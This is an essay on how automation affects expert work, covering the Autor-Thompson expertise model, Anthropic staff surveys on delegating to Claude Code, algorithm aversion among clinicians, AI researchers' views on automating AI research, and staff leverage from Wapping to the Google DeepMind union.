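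The model ranks tasks by difficulty, and anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. For example, an air traffic controller could work as a crossing guard, but few crossing guards could direct aircraft. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) gives median earnings of $137,380 for the controller and $36,370 for the guard. In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines can't, including some generic ones that need no training.

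Suppose we rank all skilled tasks and all workers from 0 to 1, with the workers spread evenly. A worker of rank e can do a task of rank t if e ≥ t. In a job whose hardest task ranks 0.8, only the top 20% of workers qualify. Machines then take over tasks from the bottom up:

| Machines can do tasks up to | Skilled tasks left to people | Who qualifies | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Top 20% | High |
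| 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Top 20% | Higher, since each worker produces more |
| 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.8 | Top 20% | Higher still |
| 0.8 | None | Everyone | Falls to the level of unskilled work |

Automation makes these workers more valuable until it reaches their hardest task, and then their premium disappears. In practice, however, machines don't take over tasks in strict order of difficulty, and employers keep adding new tasks.

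To test the idea, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018, and matched them with pay and employment in 303 occupations in 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the words in the task descriptions, to avoid relying on their own opinion of each job. A word counts as expert if it is rare and appears mostly in one subject, as "elasticity" does in economics.

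The measure predicts pay fairly well. Among jobs whose workers had similar education, an extra standard deviation of expertise went with about 15% higher pay in 1980 and 19% in 2018. Changes over time also fit the theory. Relative pay rose in jobs that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones, and fell in jobs that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones. When the expertise a job required changed, employment moved in the opposite direction to pay.

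Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with problems that needed specialised knowledge, whereas inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62m | 1.11m | $13.07 | $18.17 |
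| Inventory clerks | 0.54m | 1.48m | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose 39% while their numbers fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks nearly tripled in number, and their pay fell 13%. Warehousing grew and much else changed over these four decades, so Autor and Thompson also ran a broader test. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. Pay later fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

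The word measure can give difficult tasks low scores when their descriptions use common words, which is a problem for assessing research jobs. Autor and Thompson mention one such task, a physicist's work devising procedures for testing materials. "Decide which experiment to run" would also score low, though it may be the most valuable thing a senior researcher does.

Bottle blowing fits the model less well. The Owens machine removed the expert task, so under the model attendants should have entered the trade in large numbers. In 1924 the industry had only about 1,500 attendants for automatic machines, and the total number of skilled and semi-skilled workers had fallen from 10,000 to under 3,000. The model assumes that when the price falls, demand rises more than proportionally, but demand for bottles did not. Employment of accounting clerks may have fallen for a similar reason. Autor and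 Thompson acknowledge that employers may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

The model's data also stop in 2018, before ChatGPT. In a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), Autor said it was still unclear which tasks AI would remove. He gave taxi driving as an example of what could happen to experts. Once navigation software could find the routes, the number of drivers rose 249% between 2000 and 2020 while pay stagnated.

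### What Anthropic's staff handed over in 2025

The most detailed account of how lab staff divide their work with AI is more than a year old. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of their work with its coding agent, Claude Code. Survey respondents said they used Claude in an average of 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive on average, up from 20%. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

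The people using Claude mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. About 44% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. One person said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. The group kept high-level planning for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. The FORTRAN priesthood wanted a similar division of work, with machines doing only the drudgery.

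Many said the line between the two kept shifting. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of what staff used Claude Code for, and building new features rose from 14% to 37%. The agent's longest run of actions without human input averaged 21, up from about 10. The percentages are shares of the agent's use, so they don't show how much design work people had stopped doing themselves.

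Staff disagreed about whether the change was welcome. Some were glad to get more done and found they cared more about what the code did than about writing it. One person with 25 years of programming experience called it the end of an era. Another said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Yet according to the survey, the same workforce doubled its use of Claude in a year. They seem to have accepted a long-term threat in return for work that was faster and often more interesting for now.

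Several people worried about supervising Claude, because checking its code takes the same skills they lose when they stop writing code. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work alone. Some occasionally solved a problem without AI to maintain their skills. Others thought they could recover the skills if they needed them, a belief that trials of skill loss can test.

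Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* probably makes staff look more enthusiastic than they were. They knew their answers weren't anonymous, and their employer sells the product. About half responded to a general invitation, which would have attracted people with strong views. The survey also asked them to recall their use a year earlier and choose a band 20 percentage points wide, so the rise in use from 28% to 59% is only approximate.

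More recent figures from the labs mostly measure what agents do rather than how staff feel. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, by users in many occupations. People still made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject of their task succeeded more often. But on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers.

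That last result suggests agents may affect researchers and engineers differently. For a researcher whose main skill is choosing experiments, coding is a supporting task, and losing it should make her more valuable, as losing supporting tasks did for the accounting clerks. For an engineer whose main skill is coding, agents remove the expert part of the job and let researchers do it themselves. We should therefore expect engineers to resist first, unless they can move into designing systems or supervising agents.

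### When too little valued work remains

Pay is a poor predictor of when a job will lose its value. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay keeps rising until machines reach the hardest task, so workers have the least reason to resist just before they lose their wage premium. High salaries at AI labs could equally mean that researchers' judgment will stay scarce for decades or that agents now do everything except the last few tasks that only researchers can do.

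The work left to humans can also provide few jobs, as it did for the planer operators. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide whether to scale up a system, but a lab may not need thousands of people for that. If agents cut the human time needed for each research project by 90%, a lab would have to run ten times as many projects to keep everyone busy.

A lab that automated its experiments would probably want to run many more of them. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including experiments that were too expensive to do by hand. But experiments also need computing power. A lab with ten times as many ideas and twice as many chips could not test every idea, so it would need people to choose among them. It would also pay for the chips with money it might otherwise spend on staff.

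New tasks could replace the old ones. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises research by Autor and colleagues, reports that new kinds of work create demand for scarce expertise and pay a premium. Supervising a large team of agents may be one such kind of work. But new tasks would protect researchers only if people could learn each one and earn a premium from it before agents could do it too. The blowers had about seven years between the first bottle machines and the Owens machine, whereas design work at Anthropic grew from almost none of agents' use to a tenth of it in six months.

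People may also not value the work that remains. One engineer told Anthropic that spending the day prompting Claude was not very fun or fulfilling. Someone who became a researcher to solve problems might be well paid to approve agents' solutions and still resent the change. So far staff have been able to keep the tasks they enjoy, but that may not last if agents become much better at them. A researcher who insisted on designing her own experiments would fall behind if an agent could design ten good ones overnight.

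### When beginners cannot get in

The Linotype also changed who could become a printer. Before it arrived, apprentices soon learned to set plain text and did so for low wages, so employers profited from training them. The machine took over that work, which gave employers less reason to take on apprentices. The union weakened this incentive further because it wanted the new jobs for its displaced members. From 1894 it let apprentices use the machines only in the last six weeks of their training, and in practice only if they earned full pay. It extended this period to three months in 1899, but didn't let employers use what apprentices produced on the machines until 1903.

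Printers already in the trade benefited. They had complained for decades of too many apprentices, and Barnett considered the decline in apprentices a healthy change that made work steadier. When a machine takes over the simple tasks, experts' work can therefore become more valuable while fewer people train to compete with them. As on the docks, this harms the people who would have entered the trade later.

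The labs may be repeating this without a union. Junior positions have already become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. In the 2025 interviews, a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked him fewer questions, though he admitted that Claude gave better answers and that they learned faster. A senior colleague said that a beginner would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning and not blindly accept what the model wrote. She could judge Claude's answers because she had learned to program the hard way.

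This creates a problem that the printers did not have. A proofreader could see a Linotype operator's mistakes on the page, but a researcher who can't tell that an agent has misread an experiment may pass the mistake on to the next model. Labs will need people who can catch such errors for as long as they rely on human approval, and today's experts learned to catch them by doing the tasks that agents now do.

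A lab could pay juniors to do some of this work by hand, which some of Anthropic's engineers already choose to do. But this training would cost money, slow research and take years, and juniors who become good at the work could leave for a rival. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company that expects to meet such a date has little reason to start training a graduate who would be ready in 2030.

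## Why experts distrust some tools and build others

Experts have also rejected tools for reasons that had little to do with pay. Since the 1950s, many psychologists and doctors have kept trusting their own judgment even though simple formulas matched or beat it. AI researchers, by contrast, are building systems that many of them consider dangerous and that may take over their own work.

### Formulas against clinicians

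In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. An expert can study the case and form a judgment, or a clerk can put a few facts, such as age and past convictions, into a formula with fixed weights. Meehl reviewed 20 studies, and the formulas did at least as well as the experts in almost all of them. Daniel Kahneman later wrote that clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas with "hostility and disbelief" (recounted in Logg, Minson and Moore, *Algorithm appreciation*, 2019).

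Later evidence mostly supported Meehl. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that the formulas were 10% more accurate on average. Nearly half of the studies clearly favoured the formula, nearly half showed no clear difference, and eight favoured the clinician. (Meehl's summary, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the share favouring clinicians at "not more than 5 percent", slightly less than eight in 136.) Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula costs less to use because a clerk can apply it in minutes.

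A formula always gives the same forecast from the same facts, while fatigue or a vivid detail can sway an expert. Experts also rarely learn how their long-range forecasts turned out, so they have little chance to notice that a formula does better.

Experts are right to distrust a formula when they have relevant information that it leaves out. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts, usually correctly, that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Meehl and Grove thought the eight results in favour of clinicians came partly from chance and partly from clinicians having more information than the formula used. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions far too often.

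Doctors sometimes lost little accuracy by ignoring formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than a doctor's judgment. No rule both missed fewer cases than doctors did and correctly ruled out the disease in more people. Usually, either the rule or the doctor missed more cases, while the other raised more false alarms.

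### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments in which people could bet on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw how the model's forecasts for 15 students compared with the actual results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

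The model was off by 22 percentile points on average and the participants by 27, so betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four experiments that tested this, this held even for people who had watched the model beat the human forecaster. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, while seeing a human's larger errors mostly had little effect on their confidence in the human.

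Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against somebody else than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom an algorithm threatens to replace. The evidence is a comparison between separate experiments, and participants risked only a few dollars. But it does suggest that attachment to one's own judgment can produce resistance even when no job is at stake.

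People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to other people's. Logg and colleagues asked people to make an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice, so someone who first guessed 150 pounds, saw advice of 160 and changed to 155 had moved 50% of the way. When participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards advice they thought came from an algorithm, but only 30% towards the same advice when they thought it came from other people.

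Professionals behaved differently in another experiment, in which Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups guessed the weight and made forecasts about Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain's departure from the EU. The professionals relied little on any advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. Among participants who received the algorithm's advice, the public's final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

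These experts seem to have trusted themselves too much, rather than distrusted machines in particular. The accuracy result depends on only three events, though, and the advice was poor on one of them. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions by the end of 2016, and they came on 29 December, so anyone with a higher estimate was right to ignore it.

Control over an algorithm can reduce aversion to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A clinician usually gets a finished formula and can only use it or ignore it. Lab researchers write an agent's instructions, correct its work and can often help to change the model itself. This evidence suggests that they will accept agents more readily than clinicians accepted formulas, even if the two groups were equally proud of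 their judgment.

### Good advice, badly combined

Radiologists approve what AI finds, so the value of their approval depends on how well they combine its advice with their own reading. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with no other information, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

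The AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists did better when the predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as separate evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same image. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is nine times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. A patient with the shadow then has a 50% chance of having the disease. The AI flags this patient too, and its flags are also nine times as common in patients with the disease.

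| What the AI's flag is based on | Correct chance of disease | If the radiologist treats the flag as separate evidence | If she does so but gives it half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Something she could not see | 90% | 90% | 75% |

(In odds, the shadow takes the chance from 1:9 to 1:1. A separate flag at full weight multiplies this by nine, and at half weight by the square root of nine, or three.)

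Trusting the AI more would make her less accurate in the top row, where the flag adds no new information, and more accurate in the bottom row. Telling experts to trust the AI is therefore not enough, because they also need to know what its advice is based on. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

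### Newer systems and the opposite mistake

Most of these experiments used simple statistical models, and the X-ray classifier is seven years old. Recent language models can also read a patient's history and discuss a diagnosis. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI working alone may soon give better care than doctors who use it.

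Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 doctors scored 15.9% on 302 of those cases. The essay also cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI achieved alone. In such cases, doctors who insist on making the final decision may harm patients.

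Two of the four co-authors have a financial interest in this conclusion, since Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and Neal Khosla runs an AI health company. Most of their evidence also comes from simulated cases. The American Medical Association, whose members also have an interest, disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". In a survey by the association in March, 30% of doctors who use AI said they used it to create treatment plans, but only 17% said they used it to assist with diagnoses, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

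Doctors can also trust AI too much. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on their reasoning. The trial ran in Pakistan in mid-2025 and used GPT-4o, which was then a year old. Newer models probably make fewer serious errors, but doctors may then be less likely to check for them.

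MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI to a human only when they thought the AI was more capable and the task didn't need personal treatment. Patients may reject an AI that diagnoses skin cancer well because they want to be treated as individuals. Writing code for an experiment doesn't require personal treatment, and a researcher can run the code to see whether it works. AI researchers may therefore accept agents partly because of the kind of work they do.

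### AI researchers underrated their tools too

AI researchers have sometimes doubted AI's ability to do their work. Owen (2024) interviewed eight of them for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Six doubted that AI could soon carry out a well-defined experiment or fix a difficult bug by itself. One of the eight called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% over the next five years an extremely optimistic upper bound. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated their average productivity gain at 50%.

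These were eight people's guesses, and Anthropic's figure is also a guess. Still, the doubters resemble Meehl's psychologists and the programmers who dismissed compilers. Unlike those groups, the AI field as a whole kept building the tools. Doubt may even have made this easier, since a researcher who thinks a machine can't replace her has little reason to fear helping to build it.

### What 25 researchers said about the risk

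By 2025 many AI researchers took the possibility seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people said that it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than institutions could adapt. The loss of jobs or human relevance came up in only six interviews. In one of them, a professor said that companies would need fewer researchers and that "you become irrelevant."

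The interviews also suggest that much of this work could happen out of public view. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for themselves. Opinion was more divided in a narrower count in the paper. Of 20 people who gave a clear answer about models that can speed up AI research, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

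Most lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automation through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas. People who had left labs had mixed views. One participant said that people inside a lab remember what models could do two years ago and which arguments proved wrong. Academics' reasons for scepticism included decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Some participants added that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

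We can't tell from the interviews how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, ten of whom came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who worry about automated AI research were probably more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it. A single researcher sorted the themes, so the counts are rough. The interviews took place before agents led much of the work at labs, and more people might mention their jobs today.

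### Four reasons to build it anyway

Job loss came up in only six of 25 interviews, which suggests that it isn't most researchers' main concern. Field and colleagues asked participants why they had gone into their work but did not report the answers, so we have only indirect evidence for four possible motives that don't involve money.

**They want the systems to exist.** Some people join a lab hoping to build an AI that can do research, whereas few people became dockers hoping to see machines load ships. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often move from universities to labs. These moves could explain much of the split between university and lab researchers, but so could what people see after joining a lab. Separating the two explanations would require asking researchers for their views before they join and again a year or two later. The interviews also provide much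 better evidence about whether researchers think automation is possible than about whether they want it.

**Building tools can earn experts respect.** Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. Doctors may therefore lose respect when they defer to a formula. Automating experiments may instead improve a lab researcher's reputation. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders bring up AI improving itself and encourage staff to discuss it, including their worries, but one PhD student said that an academic who brought it up might look like a crackpot.

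These remarks are about which opinions people can voice, and are weak evidence about who wins promotion or admiration. If status is a major motive, researchers should become less enthusiastic about automating their work once agents start getting the credit for the best ideas. It will be harder for researchers to take pride in a model that another model designed than it was for programmers to take pride in building the FORTRAN compiler.

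**A rival will automate the work if they don't.** Suppose three labs each have a 70% chance of automating AI research by a certain date, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. If one lab stops, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.3², or 91%. That lab would give up its lead to reduce the chance by about six percentage points, and one employee's refusal would reduce it far less.

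But if all three labs reason this way, they produce the outcome that each calls inevitable, when the chance would be zero if they all stopped. The calculation also leaves out the labs' influence on one another. They copy ideas, hire each other's staff and speed up when a competitor does, so one lab's decision to stop could slow the others down.

The participants were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a lab crossed them. Researchers who would prefer to stop but fear their rivals should welcome a rule that binds everyone, but one lab researcher called checking compliance "a nightmare". Researchers with such doubts may fear their rivals, since a rule nobody can check would hold back only the honest labs, or they may simply want to carry on. A reliable way to check compliance would help to show which researchers really would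 prefer to stop.

**They think their presence makes the outcome safer.** A careful researcher might insist on a test her replacement would skip, or notice a problem her replacement would miss. Some researchers may be right about this, but not every lab can be the most careful one.

This belief is also hard to reconcile with the argument about rivals. A researcher who says that refusing would make no difference, because the lab would replace her, must explain why her replacement couldn't influence safety just as well. One possible answer is that a single person may have no effect on whether a lab automates research but a real effect on how, for example by designing the test used to decide when agents may work unsupervised. Researchers who stay for this reason should be able to name a decision they changed, and should be more willing to leave if the lab stops listening to them.

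Field and colleagues' interviews offer some support for the first explanation, since participants described believers moving to labs. The rivalry argument is plausible, and participants often mentioned competition, but mostly to explain what companies do. The evidence on standing concerns what people can say at work. The interviews provide almost no evidence either way on the belief that staying makes AI safer.

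### How people can fear a project and work on it

Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most serious AI risks, but the ranking doesn't show how likely they thought a disaster was. A researcher may think there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe and expect huge benefits otherwise. Others might want the project to succeed, but more slowly. Seventeen participants worried that society would not keep up, which is a reason to slow down but not necessarily to stop for good.

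Even someone who thinks the whole project is a mistake may decide to stay because she thinks leaving would make it more dangerous. For example, a safety researcher might put the chance of disaster at 10% and think it would rise to 10.01% if a less careful person took her job.

She can't check an estimate this small, and it may leave out a side effect of her work. If the work also makes the agents better at research, automation may arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. If that adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk, she does more harm than good by staying. Many safety researchers face this problem, because a method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more useful researcher.

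People can also avoid making the calculation. A lab researcher spends most of the week on small tasks, such as fixing an agent's code or comparing two training runs, and none of them feels like a decision to automate AI research. A clinician who is given a formula has to choose in each case between its answer and her own, whereas a researcher who improves an agent may never have to choose between the agent and herself.

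## When staff act together, and when they can be replaced

A researcher who refuses on her own to work on agents changes almost nothing, because a colleague can take over. If all her colleagues refuse too, the lab may have to stop. Their leverage depends on how much output the lab loses each day (v) and how many days it needs to replace them (T):

leverage = v × T

If a walkout costs a lab $20m a day and the lab needs 60 days to find replacements, staff can threaten it with a loss of $1.2bn, minus the wages it saves.

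### Why leverage can rise before it disappears

The value of v need not fall steadily as AI takes over more tasks. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 200 projects a month. Without AI, each researcher completes a tenth of a project a month, so the lab finishes 100. If AI then learns to do 90% of the tasks in every project, but a person must still do the rest, each researcher can complete a whole project a month, and the chips limit the lab to 200.

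| Tasks AI can do | Projects finished per month | Lost if half the staff walk out | Lost if everyone walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 90% of every project | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All | 200 | 0 | 0 |

When AI can do 90% of the work, a walkout by all staff still stops every project at the lab, which is twice as many as it would have stopped before. Once AI can also do the last 10%, the lab can keep all its projects running during a walkout.

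A partial walkout stops being effective much earlier. At the 90% stage, 200 people are enough to use all the chips, so more than 800 of the 1,000 would have to walk out before the lab lost any projects. If the lab laid off the 800 it didn't need, it would again need every one of the remaining 200.

Real projects are less all-or-nothing than this. A lab without its staff could choose the projects that agents handle best or accept worse results, so the staff's leverage would probably start to fall before AI could do all of their work. A lab can also keep selling its existing models while nobody works on the next one. A research strike therefore mainly delays the lab, which does it serious harm only in a close race.

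### Fleet Street and Wapping

Britain's national newspapers, many of them based around Fleet Street in London, had no such protection. Nobody buys yesterday's paper, so when printers stopped an edition, the owner lost its sales and advertising for good. Owners also hired printers through the unions, which made replacements hard to find. Because v and T were both large, the printers won high pay and more jobs than the presses needed, and they sometimes refused to print particular pages.

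In December 1978 the owners of *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* stopped publishing both papers to force the unions to accept computer typesetting and smaller crews. They kept the papers closed for almost a year, lost tens of millions of pounds and reopened with the printers still in control of typesetting. Rupert Murdoch's News International, which already owned *The Sun* and the *News of the World*, bought the papers in 1981.

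News International also built a printing plant at Wapping, in east London. In 1985 it said the plant was for a new evening paper, the *London Post*, but it was secretly preparing to print all four of its existing papers there. It installed a computer system that let journalists typeset their own articles, and the electricians' union helped it recruit other workers, many from outside London. It arranged for lorries to deliver the papers because railway workers might have refused to carry them. Its lawyers advised that the cheapest way to get rid of the printers was to dismiss them while they were on strike.

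Talks between News International and the print unions broke down over the company's terms, which included a ban on strikes. About 5,500 people walked out on 24 January 1986. The company dismissed them and printed its papers at its new plant in Wapping that weekend. Most of its journalists accepted a pay rise and moved there.

The dismissed workers picketed Wapping for a year, often clashing with the police. Their largest union told members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle the papers. Recent laws had banned such sympathy action, and a court seized the union's funds. The strike collapsed in February 1987. The strikers got compensation but not their jobs back, and the company did not recognise their unions.

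In January 1986 the printers' v was as high as ever, because a missed edition still cost a great deal of money. But their T, the time needed to replace them, had fallen from about a year to almost nothing, and they learned this only after going on strike. New York's printers could also be replaced by 1974, but their contracts still restricted the use of the machines, so publishers guaranteed them jobs for life in exchange for their agreement. News International had a new plant, new workers and a favourable law, so it needed much less from the union.

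A lab could prepare similarly by testing whether agents can run whole projects without researchers. These tests would be harder to hide than the work at Wapping, because lab staff build and test the agents themselves, whereas printers had no part in setting up the new computers. But the tests might look like any other evaluation, and only a small team would need to know why management wanted them. A lab could also replace staff by running more copies of a model it already had, while News International needed hundreds of new people to replace the printers.

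### Two early victories

Lab staff first showed their collective influence in 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The victory cost Google little because the contract was small, and it did not stop Maven. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that the data company Palantir took over the work, and that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

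OpenAI's staff won much faster in November 2023. On a Friday, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

The threat worked because almost everyone signed and nobody could have replaced 700 of them in time. They each risked unusually little by resisting, since Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered an upcoming sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86bn.

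This is the clearest case of lab staff using their leverage, and they used it to defeat a check on their lab. OpenAI had given a non-profit board the power to dismiss the chief executive so that somebody could put the mission ahead of profit. Whether or not the board used that power wisely, its members learned that they could not use it against the wishes of nearly all the staff.

Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early-2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, attributes this strength to the scarcity of talent. It quotes an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but adds that the number had since grown. It also cautions that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a risky model, that executives control the budget, and that when people resign in protest, others with similar ideas often take their place.

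### The letters on military use

Later protests against military contracts had less success. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, Lovely reports. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to sign an agreement with the Pentagon without guarantees that the military would not use its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk.

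Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI then signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for those two purposes. More than 600 people at Google later asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified work altogether. Google still signed an agreement that allows "any lawful use" in classified work. OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection signed too.

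These letters were weaker than the OpenAI staff letter of 2023. The signatories at Google made up well under 1% of its workforce and did not threaten to leave. The Pentagon had seven suppliers and could have done without any one of them. Even a complete walkout at Google might have changed the company's policy without changing what the military could do, as the Maven protest had.

### A union at Google DeepMind

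In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, a first for a frontier lab, according to Lovely. They want Google to promise not to build technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. If Google refuses, they are considering "research strikes", *The Guardian* reported, in which they would keep making minor updates but avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini substantially.

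A research strike would cost staff little, because they would still draw their salaries. It might also be hard to detect, since promising research often fails for ordinary reasons. But a secret strike puts no pressure on managers until they know about it, and they can then look for the people responsible. British unions must hold a ballot and notify the employer to get legal protection for a strike, so a secret slowdown would probably have none. AI agents weaken the tactic further, because a manager who suspects that a researcher is withholding a good idea can ask agents to try a hundred variations of it.

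The vote in May did not force Google to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, says that meetings about voluntary recognition left staff feeling ignored. On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, for confirmation that they had enough support for a formal ballot. The result would bind the company. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

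The ballot had not taken place by 1 December. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that it would cover 1,200 people in London (WIRED's figure was roughly 1,000) and that the union needs more votes for than against. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will now let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, following a change in the law that gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

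Winning the ballot may not get the organisers what they want. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that a recognised union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies staff work on. The law supports this when the committee imposes recognition on an employer, because it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. Staff would have to win the right to refuse military work through pressure, as they would without a union. But their union could call a lawful strike, and British law now protects lawful strikers from dismissal better than it did in 1986.

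Sofia Liguori, a physicist and DeepMind researcher who formerly supported the union, has already won a concession by resigning. She left because she believed the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She also published her employment contract, which banned her for life from criticising DeepMind. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the ban, and one thought its purpose was to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the contracts retroactively.

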